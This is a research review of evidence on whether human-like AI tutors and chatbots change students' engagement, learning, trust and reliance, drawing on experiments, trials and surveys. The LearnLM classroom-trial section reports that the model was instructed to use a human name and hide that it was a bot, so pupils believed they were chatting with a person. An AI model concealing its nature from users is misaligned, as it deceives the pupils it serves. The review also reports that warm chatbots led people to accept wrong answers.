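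Heavy use can also leave results unchanged. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) reports on StudyBuddy, a chatbot for vocational students. Phrases suggesting dependence on it were common in the logs, and students asked it to verify something in only 1.5% of queries. The researchers concluded that quick answers may have made students more confident without building the skills they needed for exams.

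### What a better analysis would do

The simplest improvement is to count social cues per message instead of recording whether a student ever used one. In the example with a 5% chance of thanks, the rate is the same in short and long chats, so the false link disappears. Shao and colleagues gave each conversation a single politeness label, and data like theirs can't be used to calculate this rate. Researchers should also remove purely social messages before measuring engagement, so that a thank-you doesn't count as both social talk and engagement.

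Researchers need to measure social cues that come before the outcome. Otherwise, they could mistake a student's thanks for a correct final answer for a cause of getting it. For example, they could record the cues in a student's first five messages and measure engagement only from the sixth message onwards, such as by checking whether the student attempts the next step before asking for it. Sessions with fewer than six messages would be excluded, so the results would apply only to longer sessions.

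Comparing each student with themselves would deal with personality and other stable differences. In this invented example, Amir and Priya each use the tutor for two weeks:

| Student and week | "Thanks" per 100 messages | Problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Amir, week 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Amir, week 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Priya, week 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Priya, week 2 | 14 | 20 |

Politeness and effort seem closely linked across the four rows only because Priya says thanks more than Amir and attempts twice as many problems. Neither student attempts more problems in their more polite week, so comparing each student's own weeks would show no link.

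Factors that change from week to week would still be a problem. A student might joke more and work harder in a good mood, or do both because the topic is easy. Comparing sessions on the same assignment would help with the second problem, as would more detailed records of the work. *Brief but Impactful* (2026) matches transcripts of human tutoring with moment-to-moment logs from the AI tutoring software students were using, to find which parts of a conversation coincide with gains in productivity. Researchers could do the same with a student's messages to an AI tutor, though only an experiment could rule out every other cause.

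To study learning, researchers would also need a test that students take without AI. StudyChat includes results from such exams, along with labels for greetings and gratitude. But it has only about one purely social message per student, which leaves almost nothing to compare within each student. Thanks are just as scarce in the American ChatGPT histories. The ten-institution logs are large enough for this comparison, but researchers would need the students' grades.

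## Does a more human-like tutor increase engagement or learning?

A more human-like tutor tends to make students feel better about a session, and a more human-like chatbot can lead people to send somewhat more messages. There is no good evidence yet that making a tutor more human-like helps students learn. Putting a character on the screen raises test scores slightly, but lifelike characters don't seem to do better than simple ones. Very few studies have changed only an AI tutor's manner and then tested what students learned.

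### From cartoon characters to chatbots

Researchers have tested human-like tutors since the 1990s, at first as pedagogical agents, the on-screen characters in teaching software. In a 1997 study by James Lester and colleagues, about 100 middle-school students learned botany with Herman the Bug, a cartoon insect. Students thought well of the software even when the character was not very expressive, and Lester's team called this effect on students' opinions the *persona effect*. Every version of the program included Herman, so the study could not show whether students learned more because of him.

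Wording alone can have a similar effect. In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, 129 students saw a learning assistant with either human-like or plain wording. The human-like wording led to much more positive emotion (d = 2.28) and a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with someone (d = 1.14). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, so a d of 2.28 would put the average student in the human-like group above about 99% of the other group. But students were rating their own feelings, which may be a poor guide to how much they would learn.

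The psychologist Richard Mayer and others rewrote formal lessons to address the learner as "you", and students often did better on problems that required applying the material. The usual explanation is that people try harder to understand a message when someone seems to be talking to them. *An Empirical Study of a Pedagogical Agent* calls this the social cue hypothesis, but it also cites research in which on-screen characters were no more effective than plain text.

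Research on polite tutors is less consistent. *Using Qualitative Data from Targeted Interviews to Inform Rapid AIED Development* (Ocumpaugh, Hutt and colleagues, 2021) notes that many students respond well to polite software, but that some also respond well to "rude tutors" that make sarcastic remarks. The study followed 99 American sixth-graders who used Betty's Brain, a program in which pupils teach science to a character called Betty. Another character, Mr. Davis, marks Betty's quizzes and gives advice. Some of his messages began with "Hmph", which upset pupils. The researchers changed this to "Hmm" and added seven messages with hints and three with encouragement.

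Two months after their first sessions, the same pupils used the new version of Mr. Davis to study a different topic. They then rated the old version 2.1 out of 5 on average and the new one 2.8. Pupils whose opinion improved most also tended to learn more about the second topic (a correlation of 0.37).

This is weak evidence that politeness helps learning. Every pupil used the new version, so there was no comparison group, and most of the new messages gave practical help. Pupils who were doing well may also have thought better of the character giving advice. Ocumpaugh and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that the change in opinion was not linked to learning on the first topic. But success on the second topic could have improved pupils' opinion of the second version without creating that link.

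### Characters help a little, but realism may not

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. Meta-analyses of pedagogical agents mostly report *g*, which is nearly the same as *d*. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013) covers 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found a small but significant benefit. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021) found a benefit of *g* = 0.20 across 32 comparisons with 2,104 participants. A benefit of that size means the average student with a character would score higher than about 58% of students without one.

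Other reviews give higher figures. *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents* (2021), a handbook chapter, gives 0.23 for remembering the material and 0.45 for applying it to new problems. *Effects of cueing interventions on online learning outcomes* reports 0.63 for social cues in online lessons, a category that includes on-screen agents and teachers' gestures. Pointing gestures also show students where to look, so part of that benefit may not come from human-likeness.

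*Do Generative AI-Powered Pedagogical Agents Improve Learners' Academic Performance Effectively?* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies and found a benefit of 0.40. This measures the effect of having an agent at all, and an agent that answers questions and explains mistakes would help a student even if it had no name or personality. The agent's role in the lesson made no difference. Agents that communicated in more than one form did better than those that used text alone, but those studies may also have differed in subject, teaching method or quality.

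The most useful result for designers in the 2021 meta-analysis is that two-dimensional characters had a benefit of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for three-dimensional ones, which usually look more lifelike. Voice, movement and gestures mostly made no difference. This suggests that developers shouldn't expect a more lifelike character to teach better, but it too is a comparison between studies, so it doesn't prove that realism is harmful.

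Some smaller studies had similar results. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes experiments in which schoolchildren remembered more from teaching illustrations with some human-like detail, though not the maximum amount. In *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice*, students learned most from an animated character with a human voice. The researchers advise designers to match a character's image and voice rather than pursue realism in either.

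The benefits may be so small partly because a character also competes with the lesson for attention. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load* combined 37 comparisons from 24 papers and found that agents had almost no effect on how mentally demanding students found a lesson (g = −0.053). The researchers think that emotional support makes the material easier to process, but the extra thing to look at makes it harder, so the two effects cancel out. That is plausible, but the average would also be near zero if agents did neither. The review of online lessons is somewhat better evidence of distraction, because it found that combining several kinds of cue had a negative effect.

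Age may matter too. The 2013 review found larger benefits for schoolchildren than for older students, but the 2021 review found no such advantage. A newer and larger analysis, *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), supports using characters in schools.

### The cross-country chatbot experiments

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of human-like chatbot design. The researchers recruited 3,500 survey panel members, rather than students in a course, for short chats about everyday topics such as food. They did not measure learning, but their results are still useful because they deliberately changed the chatbot's design and recorded what people did.

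The first experiment explored what makes a chatbot seem human. It involved 1,100 people in ten countries, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others. They chatted in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for four to five minutes. They knew it was an AI, and its instructions prevented it from claiming to be human. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it conscious to some degree.

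When people explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, they mostly discussed the conversation. About 32% mentioned how well it flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, so the 75% figure may partly reflect that the survey asked about consciousness directly. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two human coders had agreed poorly when using those categories (average kappa of 0.28).

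The second experiment involved 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Schimmelpfennig's team varied two sets of features separately:

| Features | More human-like version | Less human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, informal wording, replies that varied in speed and length | A robot emoji, neutral wording, consistently fast replies |
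| Sociability | Warmth, empathy, follow-up questions, a style adapted to the user | Factual and focused on the task |

This produced four chatbots, each used by about 600 people. On a five-point scale, people rated the one with both sets of human-like features 0.39 points more human-like than the one with neither. Each set alone raised the rating by about 0.2. The features had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was.

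People also sent slightly more messages to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25). However, this result may reflect the length of messages instead, because the paper's text describes the measure as the number of messages, while the caption of the matching chart refers to their length.

People may have sent more messages because the sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, which people tend to answer, and not because they were more interested. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the chatbot and the user may also have each written more in response to the other. If the second experiment kept the time limit from the first, people could stay for only one extra minute, so the result can't show whether a friendlier tutor would keep a student working for longer.

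Trust did not rise overall. The researchers measured it with a game in which each person received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to give to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that amount and decided how much to return. People gave almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and further tests ruled out even a fairly small difference (d = 0.20). Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly either. But the game measures whether people expect a chatbot to share, while a student who relies on a tutor needs to judge whether its explanation is correct.

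The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like features made people write more to the chatbot and raised their ratings of trust, friendship and willingness to use it again. In Japan, the human-like design without the added warmth lowered those three ratings. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

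These country results are tentative, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.40 or more. The researchers compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. At the usual threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The results are a good reason to test a tutor locally before assuming that a friendly American design will suit pupils in Japan, but they do not reliably show what users in either country prefer.

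### What human tutors changed in LearnLM's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a classroom trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform. LearnLM is a language model that Google trained for teaching. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025.

When pupils answered the first question in a unit incorrectly, the platform gave 91 of them a prewritten hint. It gave the other 74 a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it, and could edit or replace it.

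The tutors approved 74.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged. They edited the other 926, most often for pacing (44.3%), usually because the pupil had found the answer and was ready to move on. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% (about 5% of all drafts) adjusted its tone or persona.

Those changes that were only one or two characters long nearly always removed or replaced an emoji. One tutor said that LearnLM's frequent use of emojis "comes across as a bit fake" and that students notice. Another wanted to greet a returning pupil with "Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!", which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. These tutors valued friendliness but wanted it to reflect something true about the pupil.

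The tutors may also have been more concerned about pacing because it caused more trouble. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and one tutor recalled pupils getting frustrated and losing all interest in the question. Asking the same question more warmly might not have helped. However, the edits show only what 17 experienced teachers thought pupils needed. Nobody tested whether pupils responded better to the edited messages.

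Pupils did well with LearnLM:

| Outcome after a wrong answer | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because the pupil faces a new topic without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on this measure, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial shows more clearly that supervised LearnLM did better than hints.

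None of this shows whether a human-like manner helped. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name, told it to hide that it was a bot, and asked for a "creative variety of emojis". The screen looked the same whether the pupil had a human tutor or LearnLM. Pupils knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but saw no sign of it in a particular chat, so both kinds of chat appeared to be with a friendly human tutor. The hints lacked that friendliness, but pupils also couldn't ask questions about them, which is a more obvious reason for the hints' weaker results. Testing the effect of tone would require a second version of LearnLM that asked the same maths questions without the name, emojis or cheerful praise.

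### Teachy Mini

Vonschallen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing a personal tutor with an impersonal one in *Teachy Mini*, a study of a small desktop robot programmed to act as a friendly "study buddy". The robot began by asking for the learner's name, field of study, hobbies and learning preferences, and used the answers in the lesson. For example, it compared one idea to strength training for a learner who had mentioned that hobby. A control version used the same robot and language model but spoke in a neutral, factual way and did not personalise the lesson.

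The researchers randomly assigned 24 current students and recent graduates, whose average age was 31, to the two versions, 12 to each. Participants spent 30 minutes with their version learning about research methods from printed slides, and the researchers tested them before and after the session.

| Outcome | Teachy Mini | Control robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the robot (out of 7) | 5.04 | 5.01 | 0.955 |
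| Interest and enjoyment (out of 7) | 5.30 | 4.88 | 0.454 |
| Learners' rating of their own competence (out of 7) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 0.762 |
| Average gain on a seven-question test | 0.75 | 0 | 0.344 |
| Responsible behaviour by the robot (out of 7) | 5.49 | 4.47 | 0.034 |

Only the rating of responsible behaviour differed significantly (d = 0.93). That questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the robot had considered the learner's background and related its information to the slides. The researchers had programmed Teachy Mini to do both, and the control robot to do neither. People noticed this difference, but the result doesn't show that they benefited from it.

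The study had 24 people, too few to show that personal touches don't work. The researchers calculated that they needed 42 to have a good chance of detecting even a large effect. They did find a significant benefit for learning after adjusting for eight other characteristics, such as age and a preference for studying in groups. But a model with that many adjustments is unreliable with so few people, and the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

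A larger study with the same design would still not isolate the effect of friendliness, because the two robots also taught differently. In transcripts from three sessions with each robot, Teachy Mini used learners' names 86 times and mentioned their hobbies five times. It also asked 116 questions that led learners to think through the material, compared with one from the control robot. Teachy Mini could search the lecture slides and made no false statements in those transcripts, while the control robot made ten. If Teachy Mini's learners had learned much more, its questions and accuracy would have explained the difference better than its use of their names.

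### Faster replies and other causes of engagement

Designers often change several things at once when they make a tutor more human-like, including how quickly it replies. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *StudentBench* that reply speed matters. They recruited 2,383 people, mostly college-age students, to prepare for questions like those on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. Each took a test, spent an hour either working with an AI or human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help.

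Across 12 AI tutors, students sent more messages to those that replied faster. The rank correlation between reply time and number of messages was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a faster tutor always received more messages than a slower one. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro.

Much of this could be simple arithmetic. A student who takes one minute to read each reply and type the next message could send about 58 messages an hour to a tutor that replies in 1.9 seconds, but only about 40 to one that takes 31 seconds, even if equally interested in both. Researchers comparing a chatty tutor with a plain one therefore need to keep reply times the same, or they could mistake the effect of speed for the effect of personality.

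In the maths sessions, students who got faster replies tended to send more messages, those who sent more messages tended to answer more practice problems correctly, and those who answered more correctly tended to gain more on the second test. Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for each student's starting score and tutor, but these are still correlations. A student who asked harder questions might have waited longer for replies and also finished fewer problems. The links weren't significant in the verbal sessions. Students there sent fewer but longer messages and wrote about as many words in total, which is another reason not to treat the number of messages as a measure of effort.

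Follow-up questions and informal wording are more likely than reply speed to explain the extra messages in the cross-country experiment. The least human-like chatbot consistently replied fast, while the human-like design varied its speed to imitate a person. But the two studies together suggest that a tutor that pauses to seem human may lose some of the back-and-forth that its friendliness encourages.

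*StudentBench* also compared AI tutors, which taught by typed chat, with human tutors, who taught by live video. Students' scores rose about as much with AI tutors as with human ones. The average difference was 0.6 percentage points in favour of human tutors, and the study ruled out a gap larger than about 4 points. This held for the maths and verbal tests combined and for maths alone. The study couldn't establish it for the verbal test alone, where human tutors had the higher average. Students with AI tutors gained about 6 points more than those who watched unrelated videos.

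A tutor evidently doesn't need a face or a voice to produce good short-term gains. But human and AI tutors differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show what a face or voice would add to the same AI tutor. The study also had no group that practised alone for an hour, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than conversation with the tutor. In a much smaller experiment, Vu and colleagues changed only how a human tutor was labelled and found no clear difference in students' ratings.

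Adding a human tutor to an AI system may help pupils more than making the system seem human. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026), pupils with human tutors as well as the AI system spent 25% to 31% more time on task and became proficient in 36% to 42% more skills than with the AI system alone. A human tutor can notice when a pupil has stopped working and step in, which a chatbot with a friendly name can't necessarily do.

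Developers can also increase engagement without changing a tutor's personality. In a field experiment described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software chose each student's next practice problem based on how that student had been working. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam, taken without AI, than students who received problems in a fixed order. The researchers' analysis suggests that the benefit came from greater engagement. The effect is small, but it is close to the 0.20 for adding an on-screen character, and it was measured on an exam in a real course.

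### Which outcomes change

| Outcome | Effect of a more human-like design | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the tutor | Often more positive, sometimes by a large amount | Students' own ratings, usually after a short session |
| Messages sent | Slightly more (d = 0.25) | Short everyday chats, not coursework |
| Time and mental effort spent on the work | Unknown | Studies changed the teaching as well, or did not measure this |
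| Test scores | A small gain from having a character, with no clear gain from making it more lifelike | Few tests with AI tutors, and none that changed manner alone |
| General trust in a chatbot | No overall change | A money-sharing game and ratings, not reliance on a tutor's answers |

The outcomes that change most are also the easiest to measure, which could mislead a school choosing between two tutors. If the school compares satisfaction ratings and message counts in a two-week pilot, the friendlier tutor will probably score higher, even if pupils learn equally well from both. Giving pupils a short test without the tutor a few weeks after the pilot would be a better basis for the decision.

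## Does human-like framing make students rely on chatbots more?

Human-like framing can make people feel closer to a chatbot and sometimes makes them trust it more, but several experiments found no effect on trust. One study found that people looking up information agreed more with a chatbot that was wrong if it was warm than if it was neutral. But no experiment seems to have tested whether students in a real course accept more of a tutor's mistakes when the tutor seems human.

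### Four outcomes that studies call reliance

Studies of reliance, trust and "dependency" measure at least four different things:

| Outcome | Usual measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ratings, such as 1 to 5 for trustworthiness | What the student does with an answer |
| Frequency of use | Chat logs, or questions about how often students use the tutor or plan to | Whether the use helps |
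| Accepting wrong answers | How often people go along with answers that researchers know are wrong | Feelings about the tutor |
| Emotional dependence | Questions about needing the chatbot or feeling distressed without it | Whether the student believes its mistakes |

A student can score high on one of these and low on another. Amir might trust a tutor's algebra completely but feel nothing for the tutor. Priya might chat with it every night for company but check all its answers against the textbook.

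Trust is especially easy to confuse with reliance. Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, define a student's trust as "willingness to rely on an AI system's guidance, feedback, and information" when the student is uncertain and has something to lose. Willingness is an attitude, so a student may have it without relying on a tutor, or may rely on one reluctantly when a deadline is close.

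Some experiments measure people's trust in an aid separately from whether they follow its advice. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 494 people judged how urgent a medical problem was, received advice from a decision aid, and could then change their answers. Average trust was about 4.5 out of 7 whether or not the researchers presented the aid as human-like. People followed the advice 79.4% of the time with the human-like presentation and 77.5% of the time in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error was wide enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect on how often people followed the advice.

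### Why usage data can't settle the question

Even a clear rise in acceptance can be good or bad for students. Suppose a tutor answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. With a plain version, students accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With a human-like version, those rates rise to 92% and 55%.

| Answers accepted, on average | Plain tutor | Human-like tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (out of 80) | 68 | 73.6 |
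| Wrong answers (out of 20) | 8 | 11 |
| Total (out of 100) | 76 | 84.6 |

The rise in accepted answers from 76 to 84.6 consists of 5.6 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. A company that tracked only the total might call this a success. Students are slightly better off if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, but slightly worse off if it does twice as much harm. It could easily do that much harm in algebra, where a student who learns a wrong rule about signs may use it in every later problem.

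The same total could also come from very different behaviour. Students would accept 84.6 answers if they accepted just under 96% of the right ones and still only 40% of the wrong ones, which would be a pure improvement. They would also reach 84.6 by accepting 85% of the right ones and 83% of the wrong ones, in which case the human-like version would only have made them believe more mistakes.

Researchers therefore need to know which answers were wrong. They also need to count *underreliance*, which is rejecting or ignoring correct output. In the example, the plain tutor's students reject 12 correct answers, and the human-like tutor's students reject 6.4. A design that made students suspicious of everything would reduce overreliance but also make the tutor much less useful.

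### Voice, "I" and tone

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, tested two common human-like features, a voice and the word "I". They analysed data from 1,485 American adults, who each clicked on 20 pre-written questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. A program that looked like a chatbot answered each one with prepared text. The answers began "Here's what I found" for some people and "Here's what the system found" for others. About half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers.

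The voice led people to rate the program as slightly more human-like, by about half a point on a 25-point scale, and its answers as more accurate. Whether the program called itself "I" or "the system" had no significant effect on either rating, which is relevant to England's rule against tutors that say "I". Participants aged 18 to 26, the group most like university students, rated the program as less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than the average participant did, but the voice affected them about as much as it affected older people.

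All the answers were accurate, so higher accuracy ratings were closer to the truth. The experiment therefore can't show whether a voice makes people believe wrong answers.

Neither feature changed how likely people said they were to check an answer elsewhere when the analysis held their accuracy and risk ratings constant. But the voice raised accuracy ratings, and people were less inclined to check answers they rated as accurate, so the voice could have slightly reduced checking, an effect this analysis would not detect.

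The data came from an earlier paper, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), which covered all 2,165 participants in the original experiment. In that analysis, the pronoun "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings, but only in one context. The two papers share most of their data, so the later one is not an independent test. Still, the effect was limited to one context and disappeared in a large subset of the same participants, so it is weak support for any rule about pronouns.

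The wording may also have been too minor to have an effect. Participants saw the same opening phrase 20 times, and Cohn and colleagues suspect that many stopped noticing it. A tutor that says "I remember you found this hard last week" uses "I" to claim a memory and a relationship, which might affect students much more than "Here's what I found".

An experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) suggests that an AI agent's style of communication affects how human it seems more than its name does. About 1,250 people each saw one of eight versions of an agent, which combined a human or machine-like photo, name and style of communication. They rated the fully human-like version as more human-like than the fully machine-like one (d = 0.35). Style of communication had the largest effect, the photo had a small, borderline effect, and the name had no effect by itself. Removing a tutor's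 name but keeping its chatty style would probably do little to change how human it seems.

Even so, the eight designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the agent. The rest came from differences between people and from chance. Experiments have to detect how this small change in perception affects trust, which may be one reason their results on trust are inconsistent.

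*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews five studies of human-like features. One surveyed people who already used a virtual assistant, and those who saw it as more human-like trusted it more. The other four were experiments, and several found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. The cross-country chatbot experiments also found no overall rise in trust from human-like design. The survey result may have differed because a relationship with an assistant takes longer to develop than most experiments last. But people who already trust their assistant may also be more inclined to describe it in human terms, which would produce the same result.

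### Do people believe a warm chatbot's mistakes?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. Participants used the chatbot to look up information and could check its answers against other sources. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. The researchers believe this influence was subconscious and that participants' uncertainty probably contributed to it.

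People differed greatly in how much they checked the chatbot's answers. Some checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a reason to check. Some of those who checked used a web search, and others asked another AI, which might repeat the same mistake. Chatbot literacy, or knowing how chatbots work and where they fail, helped people answer correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong.

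This is the kind of effect in the invented example, where acceptance of wrong answers rises from 40% to 55%. It is a good reason to worry about warm tutors, but the effect in a course could differ. It could be larger because students often know too little about a subject to notice a mistake, or smaller because they can catch mistakes through textbooks, classmates and marked homework. A student who loses marks after trusting the tutor also has a strong reason to be more careful next time.

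*Personality over Precision* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people were more forgiving of errors by more human-like chatbots. It also cites a finding that conversational tools for explaining an AI's decisions increased trust but made people more likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong. But a student can forgive a tutor's error without believing it, and a conversational tool differs from a static explanation in much more than its social manner. *Personality over Precision* concludes that researchers don't yet know how human-likeness leads to too much trust.

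### Which adolescents prefer a friend-like chatbot?

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested a much stronger difference in how a chatbot talks than "I" versus "the system". The researchers recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, to read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

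Kim's team called one chatbot's style "relational" and the other's "transparent". The relational chatbot talked like a best friend, telling the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you" and ending with "I've got your back no matter what happens." The transparent chatbot was polite but plainer. It pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings, mentioned what research shows, and suggested calmly explaining the problem to the group.

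| Adolescents' average rating (out of 5) | Friend-like | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

All the differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful. That conclusion is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31). Only the smaller gap was significant, probably because the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. The effect on trust is also less certain than the others. After further adjusting for AI use and mental health diagnoses, the researchers reported that the effects on human-likeness, likeability and closeness held up, but did not include trust.

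Adolescents and parents both tended to prefer the friend-like chatbot, adolescents more so:

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents (253) | Parents, choosing for their child (264) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plain | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out 27 adolescents and 16 parents who wanted neither chatbot, and a few who were unsure. With everyone included, about 60% of the adolescents chose the friend-like one.

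Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot were more anxious on average than those who preferred the plain one (51.3 compared with 44.9). They were also more stressed (55.8 compared with 51.6), and their parents reported worse family relationships (46.6 compared with 51.9, where a higher score is better). On these scales, 50 is the average for a reference population and most people score between 40 and 60. Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot also had worse friendships than those who liked both chatbots equally. Symptoms of depression did not differ significantly.

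Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had an average anxiety score of 51.3, which is almost exactly normal. Those who preferred the plain chatbot were less anxious on average than most people their age, but there were only about 35 of them, so their averages are uncertain. These results support a milder conclusion than Kim and colleagues' claim that the friend-like style especially appeals to vulnerable adolescents. A preference for a friendly chatbot is also far too common to identify a child who needs help.

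Kim's team can't tell which part of the friend-like style mattered, because the conversations differed at once in warmth, in promises of support, and in whether the chatbot said it had no feelings. They did not test a chatbot that was warm but still said it was a machine. The adolescents also only read the conversations, so they never used either chatbot for schoolwork or had a chance to accept a wrong answer. The study shows which style young people like, and liking could lead to more use, but it did not measure reliance.

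### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best experimental evidence on emotional dependence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants' average age was 40, and about half had full-time jobs, so this was not a study of students.

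The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text chat, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned a type of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

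| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Replies that software classified as empathetic | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

At the end of the study, people in both voice groups scored lower on problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use, than people in the text group, after adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and daily use. If a more human-like chatbot made people more dependent, one would expect the voice groups to score higher. The differences are statistically significant but very small for a five-point scale.

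However, the text version was the ordinary ChatGPT, which gave more empathetic replies than either voice. Comparing text with voice therefore mixes two kinds of human-likeness, since the text version was more empathetic but had no human-sounding voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may also have shared more by text because typing is more private than speaking.

Adjusting for daily use may also hide part of the engaging voice's effect. The engaging voice kept people talking for longer, and people who talked for longer tended to be more dependent. If longer use causes dependence, the adjustment removes the harm caused by the extra minutes. The table shows only how dependence differed between people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. A school choosing a tutor would want to know the total effect, including the effect of any extra time pupils spend with it.

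Heavier users were also lonelier, spent less time with other people, and reported more problematic use. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but every group had a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused the drop.

Among heavy users, people with impersonal topics were more emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything. The researchers think this may reflect reliance on AI for decisions and problem-solving, though they did not test that explanation. The result matters particularly for tutoring because the impersonal conversations were the closest to studying. They also contained relatively little emotional language, so a school that looked for dependence only in affectionate messages could miss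 a student who can't start an essay without the chatbot.

The study probably involved too little chatbot use to reveal serious dependence. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers asked for. After the first week, their average dependence score was only 1.45 out of 5. A student who spends two hours a night with an AI tutor before exams could respond quite differently.

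### Surveys of students

Surveys find stronger links between human-likeness and reliance than experiments do. *Addicted to AI?* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) surveyed 565 Chinese university students training to be teachers. In this study, "dependency" means behaviour, such as giving AI a task the student could do alone or using its answers without checking them. It does not include emotional dependence.

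| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI has become an indispensable part of my learning | 79% |
| I believe AI's answers are generally accurate | 71% |
| My first reaction to a task is to ask AI | 54% |
| I hand AI even tasks I could do myself | 44% |
| I adopt AI's answers without thinking deeply | 34% |
| I cannot be bothered to verify AI's conclusions | 31% |

Calling AI indispensable is less worrying than not verifying its answers, since many students would call a laptop indispensable too. But the survey didn't record what the AI told the 31% who don't verify answers, so it can't show how many mistakes they accepted. The sample was also unrepresentative, because students passed the survey on to each other through the messaging app WeChat, and about 96% of the responses came from one province, Shandong.

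Students who felt attached to AI as if to a social partner tended to depend on it more. With the other factors held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on attachment scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on dependency. Impulsivity was more strongly linked to dependency (0.40). Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were somewhat less dependent (−0.19).

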